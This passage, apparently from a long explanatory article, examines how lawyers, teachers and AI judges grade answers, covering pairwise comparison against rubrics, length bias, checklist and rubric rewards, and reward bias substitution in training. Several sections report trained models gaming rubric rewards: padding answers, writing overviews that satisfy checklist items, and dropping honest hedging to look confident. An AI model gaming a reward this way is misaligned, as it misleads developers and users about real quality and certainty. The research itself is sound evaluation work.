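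The study doesn't show which protocol produced more agreement between lawyers. In 206 cases, two lawyers scored the same answer with a rubric, and their agreement was moderate (0.442), but only three pairs of answers came up twice in the comparisons. When two lawyers compared different answers from the same two levels, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. Two people who each independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time, so the 55.3% figure shows no agreement beyond a shared general preference for the higher level.

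### How pooling widens the gap

Most of the apparent contrast between the two measures comes from pooling. A gap of 12.7 points in the win rate is modest, while the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks very large.

About 17 lawyers judged each task under each protocol. If each lawyer independently picks the better of two answers 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right only 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 points to 29. The actual results were close to this simple model. Averaged over the three kinds of pair, the pooled comparisons gave the right order in 91% of tasks, and the pooled rubric scores did so in 57%.

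The rank correlation also widens the gap because it runs from −1 to 1, while the win rate runs from 0 to 100%. Rescaled to −1 to 1, the single-judgment win rates are 0.34 and 0.08.

Yang and colleagues add that using more lawyers would not necessarily bring the rubric scores into the intended order. Pooled comparisons approach that order as long as lawyers prefer the better answer on average, even slightly. Pooled rubric scores approach whatever order the rubric tends to produce, so if a rubric gives more points to the intermediate answer, adding lawyers only makes the wrong order more certain. The pooled figure is therefore more useful for ranking systems from many judgments, and the win rate for relying on a single judgment from one lawyer.

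### Why most criteria ended in ties

To see where the rubrics failed to capture the difference, the researchers compared every answer scored at one level with every answer scored at another, checking which had more points on each criterion. They left out the criteria that deduct points.

| Pair of levels | Higher level got more | Equal | Higher level got fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
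| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

A yes-or-no criterion produces this many ties when nearly all answers pass it or nearly all fail. If excellent answers meet a typical criterion 87.6% of the time and intermediate ones 84%, both will pass or both fail in 76% of pairs, the excellent answer alone will pass in 14%, and the intermediate one alone in 10%. These figures almost exactly match the last row. The real criteria surely vary, with some met by every answer and others by none, but either way the rubric scores of the top and bottom levels differed by only three or four percentage points.

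One reason is that a criterion usually tests whether an answer contains a particular point, and the same model had read the same documents at every level. An answer gets the same credit whether it makes the point thinly or well. In a sample of five rubrics with 84 criteria, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six traits in the prompt, mostly completeness. Such a rubric barely measures whether an answer is decisive or handles an ambiguous clause with care.

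The totals were not bunched at the top of the scale, so easy rubrics don't explain the result. The deductions don't explain it either, because when the researchers dropped them, the share of tasks where excellent scored above intermediate rose only from 57% to 63%.

### Reversing the length

Average answer length rose with the intended quality level in all 30 tasks. In the median task, the excellent answers were 1.99 times as long as the intermediate ones, although the prompt told the model to be concise. In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the longer answer came from the higher level, so always picking the longer answer would have given a far higher win rate than the lawyers' 66.9%. A high win rate on these pairs is therefore weak evidence of legal judgment.

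The lawyers also had little time to read. Adults read about 240 words a minute, or about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, and the median difference in length between the two answers in a pair was 595 words. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so lawyers did some of the reading earlier, but many must have skimmed.

The win rate did not clearly depend on the size of the gap in length. It was 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7%, and 65.7% across the four quarters of pairs, ordered from the smallest gaps to the largest. Length may have hardly mattered, or lawyers may have noticed which answer was longer but not by how much.

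Yang and colleagues settled this with a follow-up experiment. They took pairs that lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent answer, and had the same model write a new answer at the lower level with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where *w_E* and *w_B* are the word counts of the excellent answer and the original lower-level one. If the excellent answer had 1,200 words and the intermediate one 600, the new intermediate answer would have about 1,800. The gap is still 600 words, but now the weaker answer is the longer one. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs, each of which they had judged before in its original form.

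| Pair | Judgments | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers went from choosing the excellent answer in seven pairs out of ten to choosing it in fewer than half. The 95% interval for the overall drop of 26.7 points runs from 11.3 to 41.1, so there was clearly a drop, but its size is uncertain.

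### Splitting the advantage in two

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that two things move the lawyers' choices away from 50%: a part *L* that belongs to length and a part *Q* that belongs to everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L* and leaves *Q* alone:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

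Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*L*, so *L* is half of 70.3 − 43.7, or 13.3 points. Adding them gives 1 + 2*Q*, so *Q* is the average of 70.3 and 43.7 minus 50, or 7.0 points. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if both answers were the same length.

The intervals are wide, running from 5.7 to 20.5 points for *L*, from 0.7 to 13.2 points for *Q*, and from 6% to 56% for the share of the advantage that remains after removing length. They also don't account for the similarity among judgments on the same task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

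Adding log odds instead of percentages, as in the Bradley–Terry model, changes the result only from 57.0% to 57.5%. The assumption that *Q* stays the same matters more. A model told to write three times as many words at an intermediate level will probably add some useful analysis, which shrinks the excellent answer's real lead. If the extra content were worth 5 points, *L* would fall to 10.8 and *Q* would rise to 9.5. If the extra words made the answer worse, for example through repetition, *L* would be larger than 13.3.

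The reversal therefore measures the whole effect of making an answer longer, including any fair credit for additional content, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate length bias. Isolating the bias would require padding that adds no content, like the extra steps in the school mathematics test described at the beginning. The lawyers had also seen the excellent answers before, and the study reports no group that judged unchanged pairs a second time, so some of the drop could come from repetition.

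Still, a longer answer written to a lower standard beat the excellent one 56.3% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the comparisons mostly detected the intended quality.

### What is left of the advantage over rubrics

The rubric's win rate was 54.2%, so most of the gap between the protocols disappears if 57.0% is the right figure for comparison. The data are consistent with the two protocols recovering quality about equally well once length is accounted for, but they don't firmly support that conclusion.

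The 57.0% and 54.2% figures come from different samples. The 57.0% is based on 300 judgments by 12 lawyers, weighted towards the easiest pairs (excellent against intermediate), with no pairs of good against intermediate. The 54.2% covers the whole group and all three kinds of pair. In the full sample, lawyers chose the better answer 66.9% of the time. If length explains the same 66% of the advantage there, accuracy by comparison would drop to about 55.8%, closer to the rubric's.

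More importantly, nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics. The 54.2% comes from answers whose better versions were also longer. A criterion that rewards the presence of a point favours an answer with more points, so the rubric could do worse when the weaker answer is the longer one. It could also do better, if lawyers using it found more errors to deduct in the longer text. The paper doesn't show which would happen. Scoring the 300 lengthened answers with the rubrics would settle this, and at 4.74 minutes each would take about 24 hours of lawyers' time.

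Speed is the advantage of comparison that this test leaves intact, though part of that speed may come from judging by length.

### The same test with AI graders

Yang and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the answers under both protocols. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them with a rubric. The table gives win rates for four of the models.

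| Judge | Holistic comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |

The two Claude models agreed with the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. They might be better judges of legal work, be more drawn to length, or share tastes with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the answers. The length reversal used only human judges, so it doesn't help to separate these explanations. A predictor using surface features such as word count, headings, list items and reading ease did better than guessing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.67 for the lawyers' choices, 0.57 for GPT-5.4's and 0.75 for those of GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model.

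With rubrics, the models in the table fell below 50%, so they tended to give higher scores to the answers meant to be worse. GPT-5.4's average credit rose with the intended level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 points, but its average deduction for errors also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. A longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong, so a rubric with deductions can penalise length in the same way as a count of false claims. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37% with them.

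If those errors were real, the excellent answers did contain more mistakes, and the intended order was partly wrong. Removing the deductions changed the lawyers' scores much less, which suggests that GPT-5.4 either found errors the lawyers missed or objected to things they accepted.

### How much blame the rubrics deserve

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak rubric results. People may find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one of them. Or legal work may have qualities, such as persuasive force or strategic sense, that experienced lawyers recognise but can't list in advance. The researchers say their design can't fully separate the two explanations. The less experienced lawyers also did better by comparison, which fits the first explanation, since they have less unspoken expertise to draw on.

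The length test suggests another, simpler explanation. A reader who sees two answers side by side can easily tell which is longer, while a reader using a rubric looks at one answer and a list of points.

The results by experience also don't fit well with the idea of unspoken expertise. Yang and colleagues report that the advantage of comparison was more consistent among highly experienced lawyers. But in comparisons, lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice chose the intended answer 74.3% of the time, and those with 20 years or more only 55.7%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by long answers, in which case their low rate would reflect good judgment. There were only seven of them, so the low rate could also be due to chance.

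*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, has a different objection. The prompt raised or lowered all six traits together, so the better answer was better in every respect. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to capture those differences. The review also points out that nobody had validated these rubrics against expert-graded answers. A poor result could therefore reflect poor rubrics, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set might have done better.

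They tested part of this objection by having the model write answers that were excellent in some traits and intermediate in others. GPT-5.4 again recovered the intended order more often by comparison (58%) than by rubric (45%). The 13-point gap is about the same as before. However, the experiment used one AI judge and no lawyers, and that judge's rubric scores are affected by the problem with deductions.

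The researchers recommend comparison as the default for testing legal AI, and rubrics when someone needs to know why an answer fell short. They also suggest using a rubric as a guide while comparing. According to *SoK*, pairwise judging with a rubric has matched ordinary rubric grading on American exams. The lawyers' preference for longer answers is a reason to be cautious about making comparison the default, especially for training, where a reward model would learn that preference along with their judgment.

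### A long rivalry in essay marking

Teachers and examiners have argued over the same choice for much longer. Researchers trace comparative judgment to a theory that the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out in 1927. In a typical exercise, many teachers choose between pairs of essays, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. *Comparative judgement in education research* lists efficiency, reliability, variety and precision as the reasons for preferring this method. Alastair Pollitt promoted an adaptive version, in which a program uses earlier choices to decide which essays to pair next, so that teachers spend fewer comparisons on pairs in which one essay is clearly better.

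The evidence on reliability is mostly good. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons from 41 papers, three quarters of them in education. They calculated two measures. Scale separation reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that isn't measurement error:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

*SD*² is the variance of the scores, and *MSE* is the average squared standard error of a score. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, reliability is 0.9. The median reliability was 0.91. Split-half reliability divides the judges into two random groups, scores the texts separately from each group's choices, and correlates the two sets of scores. Its median was lower, at 0.79, partly because each group has only half the data.

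Adaptive pairing inflates the first measure. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per text, the adaptive ones averaged 0.92 and the others 0.85. Earlier work had shown that this difference is an artefact of how the program picks the pairs, so many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing.

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) examined 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and concluded that each text needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues think ten are generally enough. In the legal study, each quality level on each task appeared in about 34 comparisons, so the study's high rank correlation after pooling is roughly what one would expect from the essay studies.

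If each text appears in ten comparisons, lawyers make an average of five comparisons per text, because each comparison covers two texts. At their median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, that takes 9.6 minutes per text, about as long as two rubric scores. So although a single comparison is quicker than a rubric score, comparing a large number of texts would save time only if the rubric needed three or more raters per text. A lawyer who saw new texts in every pair would probably need longer than 1.92 minutes.

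### What reliability leaves out

Judges who all prefer longer essays will produce very reliable scores. Whitehouse, in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, observed that reports on adaptive comparison had established reliable rankings without examining the criteria behind the judges' choices. Supporters have sometimes answered that the method is inherently valid because the judges are experts. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* rejects this argument and also calls the psychological case for the method superficial. Advocates at Loughborough University concede much of the point and summarise three of the critics' reasons: nobody has a clear definition of an expert, school students sometimes produce much the same rankings as experts, and researchers remove judges who disagree with the rest.

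Exam researchers can study what judges respond to by asking them. According to *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?*, judges in pilot exercises seldom mentioned superficial features, and said that they worked question by question and relied on the mark scheme. But judges may be swayed by length without knowing it, so such accounts are weak evidence.

Researchers can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the judgments change, as Yang and colleagues did with length. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* tested four features of exam scripts this way: appearance, handwriting, spelling and punctuation, and whether a pupil had left an answer blank or got it wrong. The reversal with lawyers adds a test of length, which that paper did not include.

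### Length in essay marks

Length also affects essay marks when raters use a rubric. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays, averaging 311 words, by secondary school students in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters had scored them from 0 to 5 using the rubric of the TOEFL, an international test of English. The rubric asks for organisation, developed ideas and accurate language. It describes what each overall score requires but does not split the score into separate points.

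The researchers had other evidence of each student's English from reading and listening tests, school grades and self-assessments. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in essay scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. Among students with the same measured proficiency, essays one standard deviation (82 words) longer scored about 0.3 points higher on average.

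This looks like length bias, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The proficiency measures may have missed some writing skill that also makes essays longer, and a 30-minute essay needs a certain length to develop an argument.

In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues separated length from quality by choosing 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same scores from the expert raters. When 84 trainee teachers each rated nine of these essays with the same rubric, they rated the shorter ones higher.

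| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

Most of the effect comes from the weak essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that trainee teachers see foreign-language writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a long weak essay contains more of them. But if the expert raters overvalued length, a short essay they scored 3 would be better than a long one they scored 3, and the trainees would be right to prefer it. The researchers think it implausible that beginners were less biased than trained raters, but they can't rule it out with their data. The legal study has the same weakness, since its standard of quality was tied to length from the start.

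Both groups in the essay study used the same rubric, but length affected their scores in opposite directions. A rubric that ends in one overall score evidently leaves raters a good deal of freedom in how they weigh length. Narrower criteria may leave less. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with both overall quality and a separate content score, but at only 0.09 with a separate score for grammar and spelling. Separate scoring there nearly removed the link with length for grammar and spelling, but not for content.

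A text's polish can also affect scores meant to measure something else. In other work they cite, trainee teachers told to grade only content still gave lower marks to essays with spelling and grammar mistakes, an instance of the halo effect.

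## AI judges with checklists, and training on their scores

A lawyer or teacher needs minutes to apply a rubric to one text, and training a language model requires scores for many thousands. Developers therefore give the rubric to another language model, known as an AI judge, and often have a model write the rubric too. This saves most of the human time, but the judge's scores may depend on length and polish as well as the rubric. If they do, training can teach the model to score higher by writing longer or more polished text that meets the rubric no better.

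### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a training reward with a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

*c* is 1 if the judge decides that answer *y* to question *x* meets criterion *j*, and 0 if not. *w* is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whether the rubric has 7 criteria or 20.

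One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with far too much acid in his blood should get in the first four hours. The model that wrote the rubric labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding a common mistake. The three answers in the table are invented.

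| Criterion | Weight | Dose only | Dose with reasons | Dose, reasons and recital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the standard formula for the full dose | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the sum, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works in the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
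| Says that the acid imbalance is severe | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrecting (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The second answer rightly scores higher than the first, because a doctor needs the reasoning. The third answer adds two sentences that repeat the blood values from the question and call the condition severe, which the doctor already knew. These sentences raise the reward by 0.19. The criteria in this rubric only reward answers for including things.

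### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In one experiment, they trained it on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
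| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. A rubric therefore supplies some of the same information as a reference answer, and splitting the judgment accounts for only part of its benefit.

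In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric, with its separate criteria, and gave one overall score. This method did better overall than the weighted sum, which the researchers call potentially brittle. The choice of weights also mattered little. In a separate test, a rubric without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues report no answer lengths, so their results don't show whether rubrics avoid length bias. Their HealthBench results don't resolve this because HealthBench, like the rubrics, gives points for what an answer contains. Their other test, GPQA-Diamond, is more independent because it uses difficult multiple-choice science questions, where longer answers earn no extra points. On that test, rubric training gave up to 7% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall score.

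Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used evaluations that control for length. Their checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a translation is in Spanish. To write a checklist, a model reads several answers of varying quality, lists the ways they could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers made checklists for 130,000 real user requests.

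A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then scored two answers to each request 25 times on every item, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as a required keyword, they also averaged in the program's result. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one in a training pair. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the clearest difference on some item and trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on them.

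They compared this with several other sources of training pairs. InFoBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's answers beat a rival's, and each has a second version that adjusts for style or length.

| Source of the training pairs | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
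|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| AI judge, ratings of four qualities | 80.0 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| AI judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| AI judge, checklist | 84.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison of a split judgment with an overall one, because both used the same judge and nearly the same prompt. The checklist did better in every column, including the adjusted ones.

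The title's claim that checklists are better than reward models holds only for some of the tests. Training on checklist scores beat training on scores from Skywork, a reward model, on all three tests of instruction following, where training with Skywork sometimes made the model worse than before. Skywork did better on the two general benchmarks, even after adjusting for length on AlpacaEval and style on Arena-Hard. The length adjustment cut the checklist's gain on AlpacaEval from 2.7 points to 0.9, which is probably within the noise, while the style adjustment raised its gain on Arena-Hard from 3.3 points to 5.6. So longer answers don't explain all of the checklist's benefit, but the adjusted scores don't show how training changed the length of the answers.

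Scoring the training pairs by machine instead of by hand took 92 hours on eight high-end processors. Using 5 scores per item cut that to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit.

### How far length sways AI judges

Researchers can measure length bias directly by lengthening the worse of two answers and checking whether the judge changes its verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs from HelpSteer3, in which people had already chosen the better answer. A model made the rejected answer wordier and the chosen one terser, changing the content as little as possible. The paper measured the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

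On the 291 length pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11% of its correct verdicts, OpenAI's o4-mini 31%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 66%, and Auto-J, a model trained as a judge, 74%. Stronger models were generally harder to mislead, so the newest judges may do better still. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers kept only pairs on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice. That removed pairs in which the rewriting had actually changed which text was better, but also any that misled Gemini. People never judged the rewritten pairs, so the study has no human rate for comparison.

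The seven reward models in the study each changed between 12.5% and 38.2% of their correct verdicts. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so scoring answers separately doesn't by itself prevent length from affecting the verdict.

AI judges may be less swayed by style when they score answers separately than when they compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge the same answers both by choosing between two and by scoring each from 1 to 7. A model then rewrote the losing answer to be wordier, more assertive or more flattering. After the wordier rewrite, the judges switched to the former loser in 35.2% of cases when comparing answers, but in only 9.25% when scoring them separately. The figures for assertiveness and flattery were almost the same.

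Both protocols used the same rewrites, so any real improvement in the rewritten answers can't explain the gap. But a judge can also be unaffected by a rewrite because it rarely separates any answers. In a second dataset, both answers followed every formatting instruction, so a tie was correct. Separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time. On pairs that do differ in quality, a judge that seldom separates answers will miss real differences along with spurious ones, as happened when lawyers scored memos with rubrics.

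The experiment had no human raters. Its single score from 1 to 7 was an overall judgment, so the result supports scoring answers separately more than it supports splitting the criteria.

### Rubrics with an official answer

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested rubrics on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six model configurations (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) wrote answers and then graded every answer three times.

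Within a question, longer answers scored higher, and the median rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Lin argues that this isn't length bias, because answers that meet more criteria are usually longer. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, but their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. The highest-scoring of the six sets came from Luna, averaged 234 characters per answer, and beat a set averaging 538 characters by 0.055.

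This is good evidence that judges with a rubric don't simply score answers by length, but weaker evidence that they have no length bias at all. The comparison has only two levels of length, one for each family of models, and the content differs between them too. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have raised their scores to match Luna's. To rule this out, the judges would have to grade padded and unpadded versions of the same answer.

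Lin also removed parts of the rubric from 12 of the questions. Agreement between the judges is on a scale where 1 means it makes no difference which judge grades an answer.

| What the judge could see | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria changed almost nothing, but removing the official answer as well sharply lowered agreement and inflated scores by 0.074 of full marks. Essays on questions with no official answer received nearly identical scores whatever the judge could see. A rubric may therefore resist padding mainly because it contains the right answer, which would also help explain the results of Gunjal and colleagues. This approach suits exam questions better than requests for advice, which have no official answer.

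No human markers graded the answers, and no judge compared them in pairs, so the study doesn't show whether people would respond to length the same way or whether pairwise judging would have done worse.

### People and AI judges on the same criteria

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match between human and AI protocols. Fifteen experienced annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, they chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for every choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average. Twelve AI judges then answered the same five questions about the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

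The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. This gap depended on the criterion and on how much the answers differed in length.

| Comparison | How much more often judges chose the longer answer than people did |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | +6.5 points |
| Relevance | +1.4 points |
| Overall quality, lengths within 25% of each other | −0.2 points |
| Overall quality, one answer at least twice as long | +9.1 points |

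AI judges agreed with people most on relevance, which a judge can check by comparing the answer with the request, and least on naturalness, which is largely a matter of taste. This suggests that an answer's length influences judges less when the criteria are checkable.

The human figure is not a measure of quality, however, because people may overvalue length too. The gap shows only how much more often the judges chose longer answers than people did. In Hindi, where the annotators favoured longer answers especially often, the judges chose them 2.8 points less often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers also had different content, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

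The annotators preferred one answer on one specific quality and the other answer on a different quality in only 10.2% of the pairs. Either the better answer was usually better all round, or a halo effect made annotators' judgments of one quality influence their judgments of the others. Only one person judged each pair, so the data can't be used to measure agreement between annotators.

The researchers also tested whether AI judges do better when they consider one criterion at a time. Using a separate request for each criterion barely changed agreement with people, lowering the average score by 0.2 points. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate requests lowered it by 3.0 points. Mikhailov and colleagues measured length bias only when judges handled all five criteria in one request, so separate requests might reduce the bias without improving agreement.

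### Correcting one bias and getting another

These tests use existing answers, but a small bias can grow much larger in training. Lamparth and colleagues studied how training affects corrections for bias and described a problem they call reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias pushes training toward another.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for length:

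$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

*R* is the reward model's score, and *λ* was 0, 4 or 8. The researchers trained four models at each setting.

| | No penalty (*λ* = 0) | Strongest penalty (*λ* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
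| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the reward model's training signal alone didn't cause the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging phrases such as "I am not certain", which add length, and that reward models treat unhedged text as more confident.

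The penalty was also severe. At its strongest setting, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by 8 points, and Zhou and colleagues found that the same reward model scored a preferred answer 9.15 points above a rejected one on average. A smaller penalty might do less harm.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change in this experiment, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. The GPQA result for rubric training has the same limitation, since multiple-choice accuracy can hold steady while open answers get worse.

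Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They construct four starting models for which every test of a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers gives the same result, even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer. After training, one model has improved cleanly, one has improved but picked up another bias, one has swapped one bias for another, and overcorrection has damaged the fourth. The developer has to examine what the models write after training to distinguish these outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to tell them apart.

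Their re-test of a published length correction shows how a fixed test can mislead. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval questions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original dependence on length.

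The proof covers any reward expressed as a single number, including a rubric score, but the training experiment used a learned reward model, so we can't assume that a rubric with a length criterion would fail in the same way. It could, because a rubric measures only the qualities on its list, and few lists include overconfidence.

### Whether criteria can penalise padding

Defenders of rubrics can reasonably reply that a rubric can penalize padding like any other fault. Viswanathan and colleagues added such a criterion after models trained on their first checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. These overviews evidently satisfied enough items to score well. The new requirement, added to every checklist with the maximum weight of 100, asked whether the answer addressed the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and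 in a suitable tone.

Whether such a criterion works depends on its weight. In the bicarbonate example, the answer with the recital earned an extra 1.0 in weight, although the recital gave the doctor no new information. The next table adds a criterion for concision, which the answer without the recital meets and the answer with it fails. The last column applies the formula for the best possible outcome of training, with a drift penalty *β* of 0.1, to a model that originally wrote the two versions equally often.

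| Weight on concision | Reward without recital | Reward with recital | Share of answers with recital after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1.00 | 87% |
| 0.3 (optional) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 78% |
| 1.0 (essential) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 20% |

Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to include concision as an optional criterion where brevity matters. At that weight, a padded answer can still score higher than a concise one. For the shorter answer to win, concision would have to count for more than an essential medical fact, and a weight that high would also punish useful detail in other answers. The problem grows with the number of criteria, because a rubric can penalize wordiness only once but can reward each added detail separately.

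The existing experiments barely test the reply. Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics and their HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, but those criteria would not have caught padding. The instructions for writing them mostly asked for things an answer might leave out, as in the bicarbonate rubric, where the pitfall is failing to mention a risk. Another of their methods used the same four equally weighted criteria for every question, including one for concision. It did worse than rubrics written for each question, which the researchers attribute to the generic criteria missing what each question needed. Some of the loss could also come from shorter answers, since HealthBench rewards content. Viswanathan and colleagues report good results with their added requirement but no scores for models trained without it, so its contribution is unknown.

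Criteria can catch faults that a simpler check would miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would accept. Mathematics is a favourable case because a judge can say what makes a step spurious. Concision is more like naturalness, the quality on which AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured longer answers most. Deductions can also be too large. In the legal study, GPT-5.4's deductions for errors cancelled the lead of the longer and supposedly better memos.

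The same survey reports that training on a mixture of rubric rewards and exact checks did better than training on either alone. Exact checks help because a model can't score higher on them by writing more, but they cover only questions with checkable answers. For other questions, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking the length, confidence and sycophancy of the trained model's answers as well as their accuracy. A developer could apply this to a rubric's concision criterion by training the same model with and without it, then having people judge both sets of answers.
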